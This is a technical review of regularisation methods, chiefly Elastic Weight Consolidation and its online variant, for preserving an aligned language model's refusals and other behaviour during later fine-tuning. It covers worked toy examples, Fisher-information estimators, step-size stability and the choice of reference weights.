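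The KL argument avoids this problem because the slope of K is zero at any checkpoint. Luo and colleagues use it for models trained by reinforcement learning without having to assume that the reward was at its maximum. For most chat models, then, the better justification for EWC is that it approximates a penalty on changes in behavior.

Springer and colleagues need an assumption about optimality because they measure lost alignment against ideal answers rather than the checkpoint's own answers. Their appendix replaces it with a condition they describe as weaker, under which every small change Δθ to the weights reduces alignment by at least about ½ΔθᵀFΔθ. But this condition still requires the slope of the alignment loss at the checkpoint to be zero, because otherwise a small enough step downhill would improve alignment and break the condition.

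### A comparison with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, both 0 at the aligned checkpoint, with Fisher values of 100 and 1. The alignment loss is then ½(100θ₁² + θ₂²). The new task's loss is ½[(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²], which is lowest when both weights are 1. At the checkpoint, the task loss is 1 and the alignment loss is 0.

Ordinary fine-tuning moves both weights to 1, which reduces the task loss to zero and raises the alignment loss to 50.5. The task loss has a curvature of 1 along both weights, so EWC with λ = 0.1 moves θ₁ by 1/(1 + 10), or 0.09, and θ₂ by 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. L2-SP moves both by 1/(1 + α).

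| Method | θ₁ | θ₂ | Alignment loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No penalty | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| L2-SP, α = 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| L2-SP, α = 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 6.3 | 0.42 |
| EWC with the Fisher values swapped, λ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 41.3 | 0.42 |

When the two methods lose the same amount of alignment, EWC achieves 58% of the possible improvement on the task and L2-SP achieves 24%. When they reach the same task loss, L2-SP loses nearly eight times as much alignment. L2-SP has to limit changes to θ₂ to protect θ₁. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a network on a series of digit-classification tasks.

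The example favors EWC as much as possible. The alignment loss is exactly quadratic, the weights do not interact, and the Fisher values are correct, so the penalty equals λ times the alignment loss and no method could find a better trade-off. Correlations between weights in a real network weaken this advantage. When the Fisher values are badly wrong, as in the last row of the table, EWC protects the unimportant weight and does far more damage than L2-SP at the same task loss.

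Even correct Fisher values give EWC no advantage over L2-SP if the new task needs only the important weight. If the task loss were ½(θ₁ − 1)², both methods would leave θ₂ at 0. Tuning either penalty would change only how far θ₁ moves, so both methods would offer the same trade-offs. Training on poisoned data may come close to this case, because it directly changes the weights that produce refusals.

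### Blends of EWC and L2-SP

If every weight has the same Fisher value c, the EWC penalty becomes (λc/2)·Σ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)², which is L2-SP with α = λc. So L2-SP is the special case of EWC in which the model's outputs are equally sensitive to every weight.

Adding a constant c to each Fisher value gives a blend of the two:

½ · Σ(λFᵢ + α)(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)², with α = λc

Huszár derives this form from weight decay. If the old training used weight decay, its prior was a bell curve centered on zero, which adds the same curvature along every weight. Laplace's approximation centers that curvature on θ₀, the peak of the posterior after training. Weight decay in the old training therefore becomes an L2-SP term in the new penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues leave this term out, which sets α to zero.

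The constant matters most for weights with Fisher values near zero. Plain EWC lets these weights move almost all the way to the new task's optimum, which is a mistake if their Fisher values are low only because the model's outputs on the prompts used for the estimate did not depend on them. In the example with swapped Fisher values, adding α = 1 cuts the alignment loss from 41.3 to 11.3 and raises the task loss from 0.42 to 0.56. With correct values, the same blend gives an alignment loss of 0.46, while plain EWC with λ = 0.62 reaches the same task loss with an alignment loss of only 0.20. A blend is worth using when the developer has reason to doubt the Fisher estimates.

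In their image experiments, Li and colleagues weighted L2-SP by the Fisher information and found no gain in accuracy on the new task. This is unsurprising, since the Fisher values estimate how much each weight matters to the old task. A fair test would compare how much of the old behavior each penalty preserves at equal accuracy on the new task.

### Which prompts to use for the Fisher information

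The Fisher information is an average over prompts, so a developer has to choose which prompts to compute it on. EWC then protects the model's behavior on prompts like those. In principle, computing the Fisher information requires no reference answers, because its definition uses answers sampled from the model.

Computing EWC's Fisher values on harmful requests that the aligned model refuses gives high values to the weights that affect those refusals. It gives little protection against other changes, such as refusing harmless questions or giving worse medical advice. Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would help preserve the boundary between the two, including any over-refusal already in the checkpoint. Helpful conversations protect the style and quality of ordinary answers, and general text protects fluency and stored knowledge.

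Averaging Fisher values over a broad mixture of prompts can understate the importance of weights behind the behavior that matters most. Suppose a weight has a Fisher value of 100 on harmful requests and 0 on everything else. If harmful requests make up 1% of the prompts, its average is 1, and EWC will anchor it no more strongly than a weight with a value of 1 on every prompt. Springer and colleagues avoid this by defining a separate Fisher matrix for each skill. A developer could multiply each matrix by a chosen factor and add the results.

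Protecting more behaviors also makes EWC more like L2-SP. Suppose refusals give the two weights of the earlier example values of 100 and 1, and helpful answers give them 1 and 100. Both weights average 50.5, so EWC pulls on them equally, as L2-SP does. EWC keeps its advantage only if some weights matter little to every behavior the developer wants to preserve. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much the Fisher matrices of different digit tasks overlapped. Tasks that differed more overlapped less in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output.

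The customer's own data are a poor choice because the penalty would then resist the changes that training is meant to make. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with output penalties. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can include a KL penalty computed on the new task's prompts. In their experiments on models that handle images and text, this penalty did not reduce forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn. They argue that KL on new prompts can substitute for KL on old ones only if the two sets are similar enough. This would limit the rule from Shenfeld and colleagues that KL on the new task predicts forgetting.

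### The step-size limit

Very large Fisher values can make training unstable. A step of gradient descent on the penalty alone multiplies each weight's displacement from θ₀ by:

1 − ηλFᵢ

If ηλFᵢ is between 0 and 1, the weight moves smoothly back toward θ₀. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots but still gets closer with each step. Above 2, every step takes it farther away. With ηλFᵢ = 3 and a starting displacement of 0.1, the next three displacements are −0.2, 0.4 and −0.8.

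This is a case of a general rule that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) prove in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. Gradient descent on a quadratic diverges if the quadratic's curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With momentum of 0.9, a common setting, the limit rises to 3.8/η. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the rule for many weights at once, with a maximum learning rate of 2 divided by the largest curvature in any direction.

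The curvature of the new task adds to that of the penalty, so training is stable only if η(h + λFᵢ) < 2 for every weight. In the two-weight example, λ = 0.1 gives a total curvature of 11 along θ₁ and requires a learning rate below 0.18. Raising λ to 1 lowers the limit to 0.02, and θ₂ has to be trained at that lower rate too. L2-SP has a similar limit, but it penalizes every weight equally, so one weight with an extreme Fisher value cannot set the limit.

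Cohen and colleagues also found that real networks can often keep training at this limit. In full-batch training, the curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. A network's loss has flatter regions where training can settle, but the EWC penalty has the same curvature everywhere, so training cannot find a flatter region of the penalty if its curvature is too high.

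One remedy is to cap the Fisher values. Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, trained an image classifier on successive groups of objects and found that a small number of weights had far higher Fisher values than the rest. Lowering λ to suit those weights would have left weights of moderate importance with too little protection, so they capped the values at 0.001, which affected only about one weight in 1,000 after the third group. To avoid overshooting, they set the maximum λ at 1/(learning rate × cap), which would be 100,000 for a learning rate of 0.01.

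Kutalev and Lapina describe a smoother cap, which replaces Fᵢ with Fᵢ/(1 + ηλFᵢ). A step on the penalty then divides the displacement by 1 + ηλFᵢ, so it cannot overshoot. When ηλFᵢ is 3, the displacement shrinks to a quarter instead of doubling and changing sign.

Adam keeps each step to roughly the learning rate, so a stiff penalty is more likely to make a weight jitter around θ₀ than to send it far away. But Adam's rescaling can also hide differences in importance. Kutalev and Lapina tested a related method that divides each weight's update by its estimated importance. Over a series of ten digit-recognition tasks, accuracy fell much further when they divided the gradients before Adam processed them than when they divided Adam's finished steps.

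EWC can avoid the rescaling in the same way as L2-SP, by applying the pull separately after Adam's step:

θᵢ ← θ̃ᵢ − ηλFᵢ(θ̃ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)

Adam then no longer shrinks the pull on the most important weights, so the developer again has to keep ηλFᵢ below 2, and preferably below 1.

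## Online EWC and the choice of reference point over repeated updates

The derivations so far cover one round of further training. A deployed model may go through many rounds, for example on medical data one month and code the next, with each round starting from the latest weights. EWC then needs a rule for choosing the reference point and for combining the Fisher values from earlier rounds.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept a separate penalty for each task. At every switch to a new task, they computed the Fisher information and added a penalty anchored at the current weights, leaving the older penalties in place. The loss for a third task, C, is then:

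loss on C + (λ/2) · ΣF_A,ᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)² + (λ/2) · ΣF_B,ᵢ(θᵢ − θ_B,ᵢ)²

θ_A and θ_B are the weights at the end of training on tasks A and B. In tests on sets of ten Atari games, with each game scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, the total score without EWC stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With EWC, the network learned to play several.

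Each separate penalty requires storing its own reference weights and Fisher values. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes per number, that is 28 GB per update, or 280 GB after ten. But memory alone is no reason to give up the original method. Kirkpatrick and colleagues noted that a sum of quadratic penalties is itself quadratic, so a developer can merge the two penalties above into one with stiffness F_A + F_B for each weight, centered on the average of θ_A and θ_B weighted by their Fisher values.

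### Counting the first task twice

Huszár objected to where the penalties are centered. Training on B already included a penalty for moving away from θ_A, so θ_B is a compromise between the two tasks. A penalty around θ_B therefore already reflects A's data, and keeping the old penalty around θ_A counts that data twice.

His alternative applies Laplace's approximation again after each task. After training on B, it approximates B's loss plus the penalty around θ_A. This sum has zero slope at θ_B because training has just minimized it. A quadratic penalty has the same curvature everywhere, so the sum's curvature at θ_B is B's Fisher information plus A's, each multiplied by its strength. The result is a single penalty centered on the latest weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together.

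To see the difference, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and the losses on A, B and C are ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)², so that every Fisher value is 1. Let λ be 1. Training on A gives θ = 0, and training on B with A's penalty gives θ = 0.5. Huszár's penalty for the third task has a stiffness of 2 and is centered on 0.5. Training on C then gives θ = 1, the same answer as training on all three tasks at once. The original method has penalties centered on 0 and 0.5 and gives θ = 0.83, which is too close to A's optimum.

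The bias does not fade as tasks accumulate. However many more tasks of this kind follow, the final weight is an average of the tasks' optima in which A counts for one half, whereas in joint training on ten tasks A would count for one tenth.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied in PNAS in 2018, defending the original penalty as empirically valid. Both sides can be right, because Huszár had already pointed out that a larger λ for later tasks partly offsets the bias, so an experimenter who tunes λ might never notice it. Good results with the original penalty therefore do not show that its derivation holds for three or more tasks.

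Huszár's derivation, like the two-task one, assumes that each round of training reaches a minimum. If training on B stops early, the gradient at θ_B is not zero, and moving the reference point to θ_B discards some of the pull toward A.

Huszár also gave a corrected version with separate penalties, for developers who want to revisit old data. It moves each penalty's center to remove the double counting. In the one-weight example, B's center moves from 0.5 to 1, B's own optimum. A developer could then drop B's penalty and train on B again without changing A's penalty.

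### Online EWC step by step

Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, turned the single penalty into a practical algorithm and named it online EWC. It keeps one set of reference weights, θ_last, and one running Fisher estimate, F*. Each update has four steps:

1. Train on the new task, adding the penalty (λ/2) · ΣγF*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ_last,ᵢ)².
2. Save the resulting weights as the new θ_last.
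3. Compute the Fisher information F of the new task at those weights, and normalize it.
4. Update the running estimate: F* ← γF* + F.

The number γ is at most 1 and sets how quickly the influence of old tasks on the penalty decays. Setting it to 1 gives Huszár's penalty. With a lower γ, the first task's Fisher values are multiplied by γ at every update. After ten updates, 60% of their original size remains at γ = 0.95 and 35% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.7, the lowest value that Schwarz and colleagues tried, 3% remains.

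Online EWC uses the decay factor γ partly to handle tasks that come back. When a network trains on a task a second time, the running total F* still contains that task's old Fisher values, and γ reduces their contribution. The decay also lets older tasks fade gradually, because a network of fixed size eventually runs out of room for new ones. It helps with stability too. If every task has similar Fisher values, F* grows without limit at γ = 1, and the largest safe learning rate keeps falling. At γ = 0.95, F* never exceeds 20 times the value for one task.

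Normalization stops a task from dominating the sum merely because its Fisher values are large. Suppose two weights have Fisher values of 0.1 and 0.001 for task A, and 1 and 10 for task B. The plain sums are 1.1 and about 10, so the penalty mainly protects the second weight, even though the first has 100 times the Fisher value for task A. If each task's values are first divided by their total, the sums are 1.08 and 0.92, and the penalty protects both weights about equally.

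Schwarz and colleagues wanted this normalization because they expected more deterministic behavior to produce larger Fisher values. In the one-weight model of refusal, more deterministic behavior produces smaller values. The Fisher value is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time but only 0.0475 when it refuses 95% of the time. Normalization helps in either case, but it treats every task equally, so a developer who thinks alignment matters more than one customer's data has to set a higher weight for alignment manually.

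The running total is also approximate because it adds Fisher values computed at different weights, and Fisher information describes a network only near the weights where it was measured. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that every old task's values should be recomputed each time the reference point moves, but call this infeasible.

Online EWC has since become a common form of the method. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) uses it, and notes that the original EWC paper did not describe its implementation well and had no official code. A published result labeled "EWC" over several tasks could therefore come from either version. The online version also has some independent theoretical support. Variational continual learning, a related method, fits an approximate posterior after each task by optimization rather than with Laplace's formula. *Generalized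 Variational Continual Learning* changes how heavily that fit weighs the data's likelihood, and recovers online EWC as a limiting case.

### What the experiments found

Schwarz and colleagues ran their main comparison on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, and treated each of its 50 alphabets as a task. The network went through the sequence up to five times. The table shows average accuracy across all the alphabets at the end of training.

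| Method | One pass | Five passes | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217 thousand |
| Original EWC | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.95 | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446 thousand |
| A separate model for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

Online EWC did slightly better than original EWC with far less storage, though the storage gap is so wide only because the original method's penalties were kept separate. The accuracy figures are weak evidence about alignment. Schwarz and colleagues tuned both methods for accuracy after five passes, and note that faster forgetting can help when tasks return. A developer who fine-tunes an aligned model usually does not repeat the alignment training, so the results after a single pass are a closer comparison. In those results, the gap of 2.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation across task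 orders (4.7 points for original EWC and 3.2 for online EWC).

They also tracked accuracy on the first alphabet alone while the network learned the other 49, and saw no significant difference between the two versions.

A test in their appendix did find a difference between original and online EWC. They trained a very small network on five digit-recognition tasks, each with the image pixels shuffled in a different fixed way, and deliberately left the settings untuned to imitate a problem too hard to solve fully. Original EWC kept higher accuracy on the first task, and with only 500 or 1,000 training steps per task, it was better on all five. With 10,000 steps, original EWC's constraint on the early weights made recent tasks harder to retain. Online EWC retained the older tasks poorly, though still better than plain training did. This fits the concern about stopping early, but it comes from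 one untuned toy network, and a different λ might have changed the ranking.

Both versions can make new tasks much harder to learn. On Atari, Schwarz and colleagues trained a network on one to five games and then measured its score on another. With original EWC, the network reached 50% to 55% of the score of a network trained on the new game alone, and with online EWC 49% to 57%. Plain fine-tuning reached 98% to 125%. They attribute the low EWC scores to the accumulation of Fisher penalties, but the scores were already this low after one earlier game and did not fall further after five. A penalty that was too strong from the start would explain that better. When the tasks were similar mazes, earlier training still helped online EWC learn a new one, though less than it helped plain fine-tuning.

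### A fixed or moving reference for alignment

Huszár's objection assumes that every task deserves equal treatment. If alignment is the first task, a developer may want the bias toward early tasks that Huszár wanted to remove. The case for a moving reference is also weaker for chat models because it rests on the Bayesian argument. Under the KL argument, a penalty centered on θ₀ limits how far behavior departs from the aligned model's, while one centered on the latest weights limits only the departure from the latest model.

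Small departures can add up when each update is measured against the model before it, as with Lisa's moving reference. Luo and colleagues proved that keeping the KL divergence below 0.005 limits the fall in the refusal rate to 5 percentage points. Ten updates that each stay within that limit relative to the previous model could still lower the rate by as much as 50 points. If the divergence is instead measured from the aligned checkpoint, the same limit keeps the total fall to 5 points.

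The one-weight model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Let the alignment loss be 5θ², with a curvature of 10, and suppose that ten customers' datasets follow, each with the loss ½(θ − 1)². All ten pull the weight away from its aligned value of 0. With λ = 1 and no normalization, the results after the tenth update are:

| Penalty | Final weight | Alignment loss | Share of possible improvement on the new task |
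|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment penalty fixed at θ₀ | 0.09 | 0.04 | 17% |
| Original EWC | 0.09 | 0.04 | 17% |
| Online EWC, γ = 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 75% |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.95 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 82% |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.9 | 0.65 | 2.12 | 88% |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.95, alignment Fisher not decayed | 0.51 | 1.32 | 76% |

Online EWC at γ = 1 gives the best compromise across all eleven datasets, so enough customer datasets can outweigh the alignment data. Exempting the alignment Fisher from decay, as in the last row, barely helps, because the penalty stays strong but pulls toward weights that have already drifted. In this example, moving the reference point does far more damage than decaying the Fisher.

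The fixed reference limits how well the model fits the customers' data here because fitting that data requires changing the same weight that alignment depends on. The example also assumes that every customer's data pushes the weight in the same direction. If the directions varied, the updates would partly cancel, and the moving reference would drift less.

A fixed reference can also undo earlier updates. Suppose the first customer's data moved a weight that the second customer's data does not affect. During the second round, nothing opposes the penalty's pull back to θ₀. With a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps of gradient descent under L2-SP with α = 1 would erase nearly all of the first customer's change. EWC with λ = 1 and an alignment Fisher value of 0.01 for that weight would erase about 10% of it.

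A developer who wants to keep both alignment and earlier updates could use two penalties:

loss on the new data + (λ_A/2) · ΣF_A,ᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)² + (λ/2) · ΣγF*ᵢ(θᵢ − θ_last,ᵢ)²

F_A is the Fisher information of the aligned checkpoint and never decays, while F* covers only the later updates. With two strengths, one can set how much alignment to protect separately from how long to remember each customer's data. In the example above, this combination also ends at 0.09, with the same low improvement on the new task. The second penalty adds to the total stiffness, so it can slow new learning further.

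The argument for a fixed reference comes from reasoning about quadratic models rather than from experiments. Schwarz and colleagues tested on alphabets, digits, games and mazes, none of which resembles refusal. An anchor also preserves a checkpoint's flaws, so a developer who later corrects the alignment itself should move the reference to the new aligned weights and recompute F_A there.

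## Estimating the Fisher information of a language model

EWC needs a Fisher value for every weight, and nobody can compute those values exactly for a language model. The available approximations differ in the computation they require, the size of their values and sometimes which weights they rank as important.

The Fisher value of weight i at the aligned checkpoint is an average inside another average:

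Fᵢ = average over prompts x of { average over answers y drawn from the model of [∂ log p_θ(y | x) / ∂θᵢ]² }, with the slope taken at θ₀

The outer average is over prompts, which the developer chooses. The inner average is over the answers the aligned model might give, weighted by their probability.

### Five estimators

*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, by Gido van de Ven, compares five estimators on image classifiers, where the "answer" is one of a few class labels:

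- The exact estimator computes the squared gradient for every possible class of every training image and weights each by the model's probability for that class.
- Exact on a subset does the same for 500 random images.
- The sampled estimator draws one class per image from the model's probabilities.
- The empirical Fisher uses the correct class from the dataset instead of a draw from the model.
- The batched estimator also uses the correct classes, but adds up the gradients of 128 images before squaring.

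The one-weight model of refusal shows how the estimators differ. When the model refuses with probability 0.95, the exact estimator gives the true value, 0.0475. An estimate from a single sampled response is 0.05², or 0.0025, about 19 times in 20 and 0.95², or 0.9025, otherwise. This estimate is correct on average but noisy. The empirical Fisher, computed on a dataset of refusals, always gives 0.0025, which is 19 times too small, and adding more refusals to the dataset would not correct it.

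Van de Ven divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. A network learned the tasks in turn, with 30 runs for each estimator. These are the results at the best λ for each:

| Estimator | Final accuracy | Standard error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.9% | 0.7 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 images | 84.6% | 0.7 | 668 s |
| Sampled | 83.8% | 0.7 | 817 s |
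| Empirical | 83.3% | 0.8 | 817 s |
| Batched | 83.4% | 0.7 | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 1.3 | 627 s |

All five estimators raised accuracy by about 14 points, so using EWC mattered far more than the choice of estimator. The exact estimator beat the empirical one by 1.6 points, which is only about 1.6 times the standard error of that difference if the runs were independent. On an easier digit-recognition benchmark, all five reached about 99%, compared with 85.4% without EWC.

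The choice of estimator had a much larger effect on λ. On the digits, the batched estimator needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, found a similar shift when they fine-tuned an image model with LoRA. Their best λ was 10⁵ with the exact estimator on 500 images and 10⁷ with the empirical Fisher, although the accuracies were close, at 88.3% and 87.9%. A λ copied from a paper that used a different estimator could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100. Van de Ven advises researchers to describe their estimator and retune λ, and to use fewer examples rather than a cruder formula when they need to save computation.

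### Squaring a batch gradient

The batched estimator is probably popular because PyTorch normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. Van de Ven found this estimator in two widely used continual-learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, and thinks it is probably the most common one in the field.

The square of a sum differs from a sum of squares because it includes cross terms:

(g₁ + g₂)² = g₁² + g₂² + 2g₁g₂

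If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the average of their squares is 1, but the square of their sum is 0. Such cancellation is systematic when the answers come from a dataset. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of the whole dataset add up to zero even if each one is large, so treating the dataset as one batch and squaring its summed gradient would give every weight a Fisher value of zero.

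If the answers are sampled independently from the model, the cross terms average to zero because the gradients do. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fishers for Free?* that a suitably scaled squared batch gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the Fisher, while dataset answers make it biased. The estimate is noisier than one made by squaring each example's gradient separately, because a batch of 128 gives one squared number per weight instead of 128.

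The scale of the Fisher estimate is easy to get wrong because training code usually averages the loss over the batch. With 128 sampled answers, the square of that averaged gradient is typically 1/128 of the Fisher value, so the developer has to multiply it by 128 or raise λ by the same factor. This may explain part of the shift in λ that van de Ven saw.

### The case against the empirical Fisher

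Supporters of the empirical Fisher argue that a well-trained model's probabilities match those in the data, so it makes little difference whether the answers are taken from the data or sampled from the model. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, reply that this holds only if the model can match the true distribution and has enough data for its size. Large networks often have too little data. They can fit their training examples almost perfectly, which shrinks each example's gradient toward zero while the curvature of the loss remains.

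High model accuracy does not guarantee that the empirical Fisher is a good approximation either. In their logistic-regression examples, it was accurate for a model with 73% accuracy and inaccurate for models with at least 85% accuracy, because only the weaker model's assumptions matched its data. They recommend the true Fisher in almost all cases, and note that sampling one label per example gives an unbiased estimate of it with the same amount of computation as the empirical version.

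Kunstner and colleagues wrote about optimizers that divide the gradient by the Fisher matrix, where very small values cause very large steps. EWC multiplies its penalty by the Fisher values, so small values protect parameters only weakly.

*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) gives a separate justification for the empirical Fisher. A small parameter update Δθ changes the loss on an old example by about gᵀΔθ, where g is that example's gradient. Squaring this change and averaging over examples gives ΔθᵀMΔθ, where M is the empirical Fisher matrix. The penalty therefore discourages changes in the loss on each stored answer, whether or not the model would have given that answer. This is reasonable if the developer wants to keep the stored answers.

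Answers to which the model assigns low probability have the most influence on the empirical Fisher. Wiest flipped 5% of the labels in a small two-class dataset, and those examples then supplied 78% of the summed diagonal of the empirical Fisher. Refusals written by people could cause a milder version of this problem. If their style differs from the model's, the largest Fisher values may belong to weights that control style.

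### From class labels to written answers

The exact estimator is infeasible for free-form text because it needs a gradient for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of ten tokens. Even fixing one answer of 100 tokens and considering every possible next token at each position takes 10 million gradients.

Counting only the most likely tokens is a poor way to reduce computation, because unlikely tokens can contribute most of the Fisher value. In the refusal example, the unlikely response has a probability of 5% but contributes 95% of the value. Exact sums remain practical when the answer is one of a few options, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test.

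Developers therefore sample answers or take them from data. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) computed an empirical Fisher from the answers to MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions. They acknowledged that this choice still needs theoretical justification. They tried values of λ from 10² to 10¹².

Wiest used a form of sampling that takes less compute on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The program runs the model once over a stored answer and draws one token at each position from the model's predicted probabilities. This avoids generating new answers, but it measures the model's predictions only along the stored ones. A developer could reduce the mismatch between the stored answers and the model's own by having the aligned model write the stored answers.

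The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A whole-response estimate adds up the tokens' gradients and squares the total, which takes one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) per answer. A token-level estimate squares each token's gradient separately and adds the squares, which takes one backward pass per token. The two estimates are equal on average for answers sampled from the model, because the cross terms between tokens average to zero, but they can differ for answers from a dataset.

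The treatment of length can change which behavior gets protected. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens, a helpful answer has 400, and every token contributes 1 to the Fisher value of some weight:

| Calculation | Refusal | Helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the summed gradient | 20 | 400 |
| The same, divided by length | 1 | 1 |
| Square of the length-averaged gradient | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

The helpful answer counts 20 times as much as the refusal in the top row and one twentieth as much in the bottom row. The bottom row comes from squaring the gradient of an ordinary training loss, which averages over tokens. The top row corresponds to the KL divergence over whole answers, which appears in the bound on the refusal rate. Dividing by length is a sensible compromise if the prompts mix short refusals with long answers.

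### Why firm refusals get small Fisher values

In the one-weight model, w is the logit (the log-odds of refusing). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusing, and it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. EWC therefore penalizes a change in the logit of a borderline refusal about 250 times as strongly as the same change for a firm one, if the weights affect both logits equally.

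This is correct for small changes, because a slight drop in the logit hardly alters a refusal rate of 99.9%. But fine-tuning can cause large changes. If the logit falls by 6.9, the refusal rate drops from 99.9% to 50%. The true KL divergence is then 0.69, while the quadratic formula gives 0.024.

Estimation errors can weaken the protection further. Wiest shows that when a model gives the right answer with probability 1 − ε, an example's contribution to the empirical Fisher shrinks in proportion to ε². The true Fisher shrinks only in proportion to ε. If the model refuses with probability 0.999, the empirical Fisher computed from refusals is 0.000001, about a thousandth of the true value. Sampling responses from the model often gives the same underestimate, because a hundred samples have a 90% chance of containing no compliant answer.

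Stock refusal phrases are likely to be the most underweighted, because once a model has begun a familiar refusal, the next few words are nearly certain and add little to the Fisher values. The explanation that follows is less predictable, so values computed on complete refusals may reflect its wording more than the decision to refuse.

Greater certainty can also raise Fisher values, as Schwarz and colleagues expected, because the Fisher value of a weight has two factors:

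F = p(1 − p) · (change in the logit per unit change in the weight)²

Networks often become more certain by amplifying their internal signals, which makes the logit more sensitive to each weight. Suppose the logit is k·w, with w = 1 at the checkpoint. The Fisher value of w is then p(1 − p)k². As certainty grows, this value first rises, from 0.20 at k = 1 (p = 0.73) to 0.44 at k = 2.4 (p = 0.92), and then falls to 0.045 at k = 7 (p = 0.999). For continuous outputs, such as a steering angle with random noise of size σ, the Fisher information about the average output is 1/σ², which keeps growing as the behavior becomes more deterministic.

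Normalizing the Fisher values for each task, as Schwarz and colleagues do, raises a set of refusal prompts to the same scale as other prompts, but firm refusals within that set still count less than borderline ones.

### Remedies for vanishing values

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, reverse the sign of every logit while computing the Fisher values. A confident correct prediction then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. Wiest instead divides each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the loss gradient at the model's output. This removes the effect of confidence and leaves only the sensitivity of the output to the weights. For the refusal logit, the results are:

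| Probability of refusing | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Reversed logits | Wiest's normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 1 |

Wiest's method also adds a small constant to the divisor, by default 1% of its median, to avoid dividing by zero. As a result, examples that the model fits far better than the median example still contribute little to the estimate.

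Liu and Chang report large gains on images. In their best case, a 100-class subset of ImageNet learned in stages, final accuracy rose from 5.8% with EWC to 58.9%. On four tasks that combine images and text, final average accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.6%, and the network learned the last task as well as with EWC. But the image experiments used PyCIL, one of the libraries in which van de Ven found squared batch gradients, so the EWC baseline may have been weak. In Wiest's tests, reversing the logits scored 56.9% on one image benchmark, against 59.8% for ordinary EWC, and matched EWC on a language benchmark.

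Reversing the logits is also poorly suited to a large vocabulary. It moves most of the probability to the tokens that the model originally rated least likely, so the Fisher values would partly protect how the model ranks implausible tokens.

Wiest's normalization raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renderings, by 2.0 points over the empirical Fisher (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). On three language tasks with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it scored 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the empirical Fisher and 57.6% for sampled tokens. Plain fine-tuning also scored 57.0%, so the language tasks could hardly have separated good estimators from bad ones.

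Neither group tested refusal. A developer could take two simpler precautions without changing the estimator. They could include borderline requests in the data used to estimate the Fisher information, because these requests give larger Fisher values and the weights behind them probably overlap with those behind firm refusals. They could also add a constant to every Fisher value, as in the blend with L2-SP, to set a minimum level of protection.

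### How many examples

Li, Dangel and colleagues describe a few hundred or a few thousand examples as typical for estimating the Fisher. Wiest used only 64 per task for the language model. If a weight's gradients roughly follow a bell curve around zero, the relative error of its estimated Fisher value is √(2/n), which is 18% for 64 examples and 6% for 500. These errors partly cancel when the penalty is summed over billions of weights, but adding examples does not remove the bias of the empirical Fisher.

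If a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000, it takes several thousand sampled responses to measure even roughly how much those rare responses contribute to the Fisher information. With a fixed number of samples, it is usually better to cover varied prompts, including borderline ones, than to sample repeatedly from prompts that the model almost always refuses.

### Memory, rounding and computing time

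The reference weights and Fisher values for a model with 7 billion weights add 28 GB to the memory that training already needs at 16 bits per number, or 56 GB at 32 bits. The reference weights can stay at 16 bits without loss if the aligned checkpoint uses that precision.

Fisher values are harder to store because squaring makes small numbers much smaller. The smallest positive number in the common float16 format is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A gradient of 10⁻⁴ has a square of 10⁻⁸, which underflows (rounds to zero), and the weight loses all protection.

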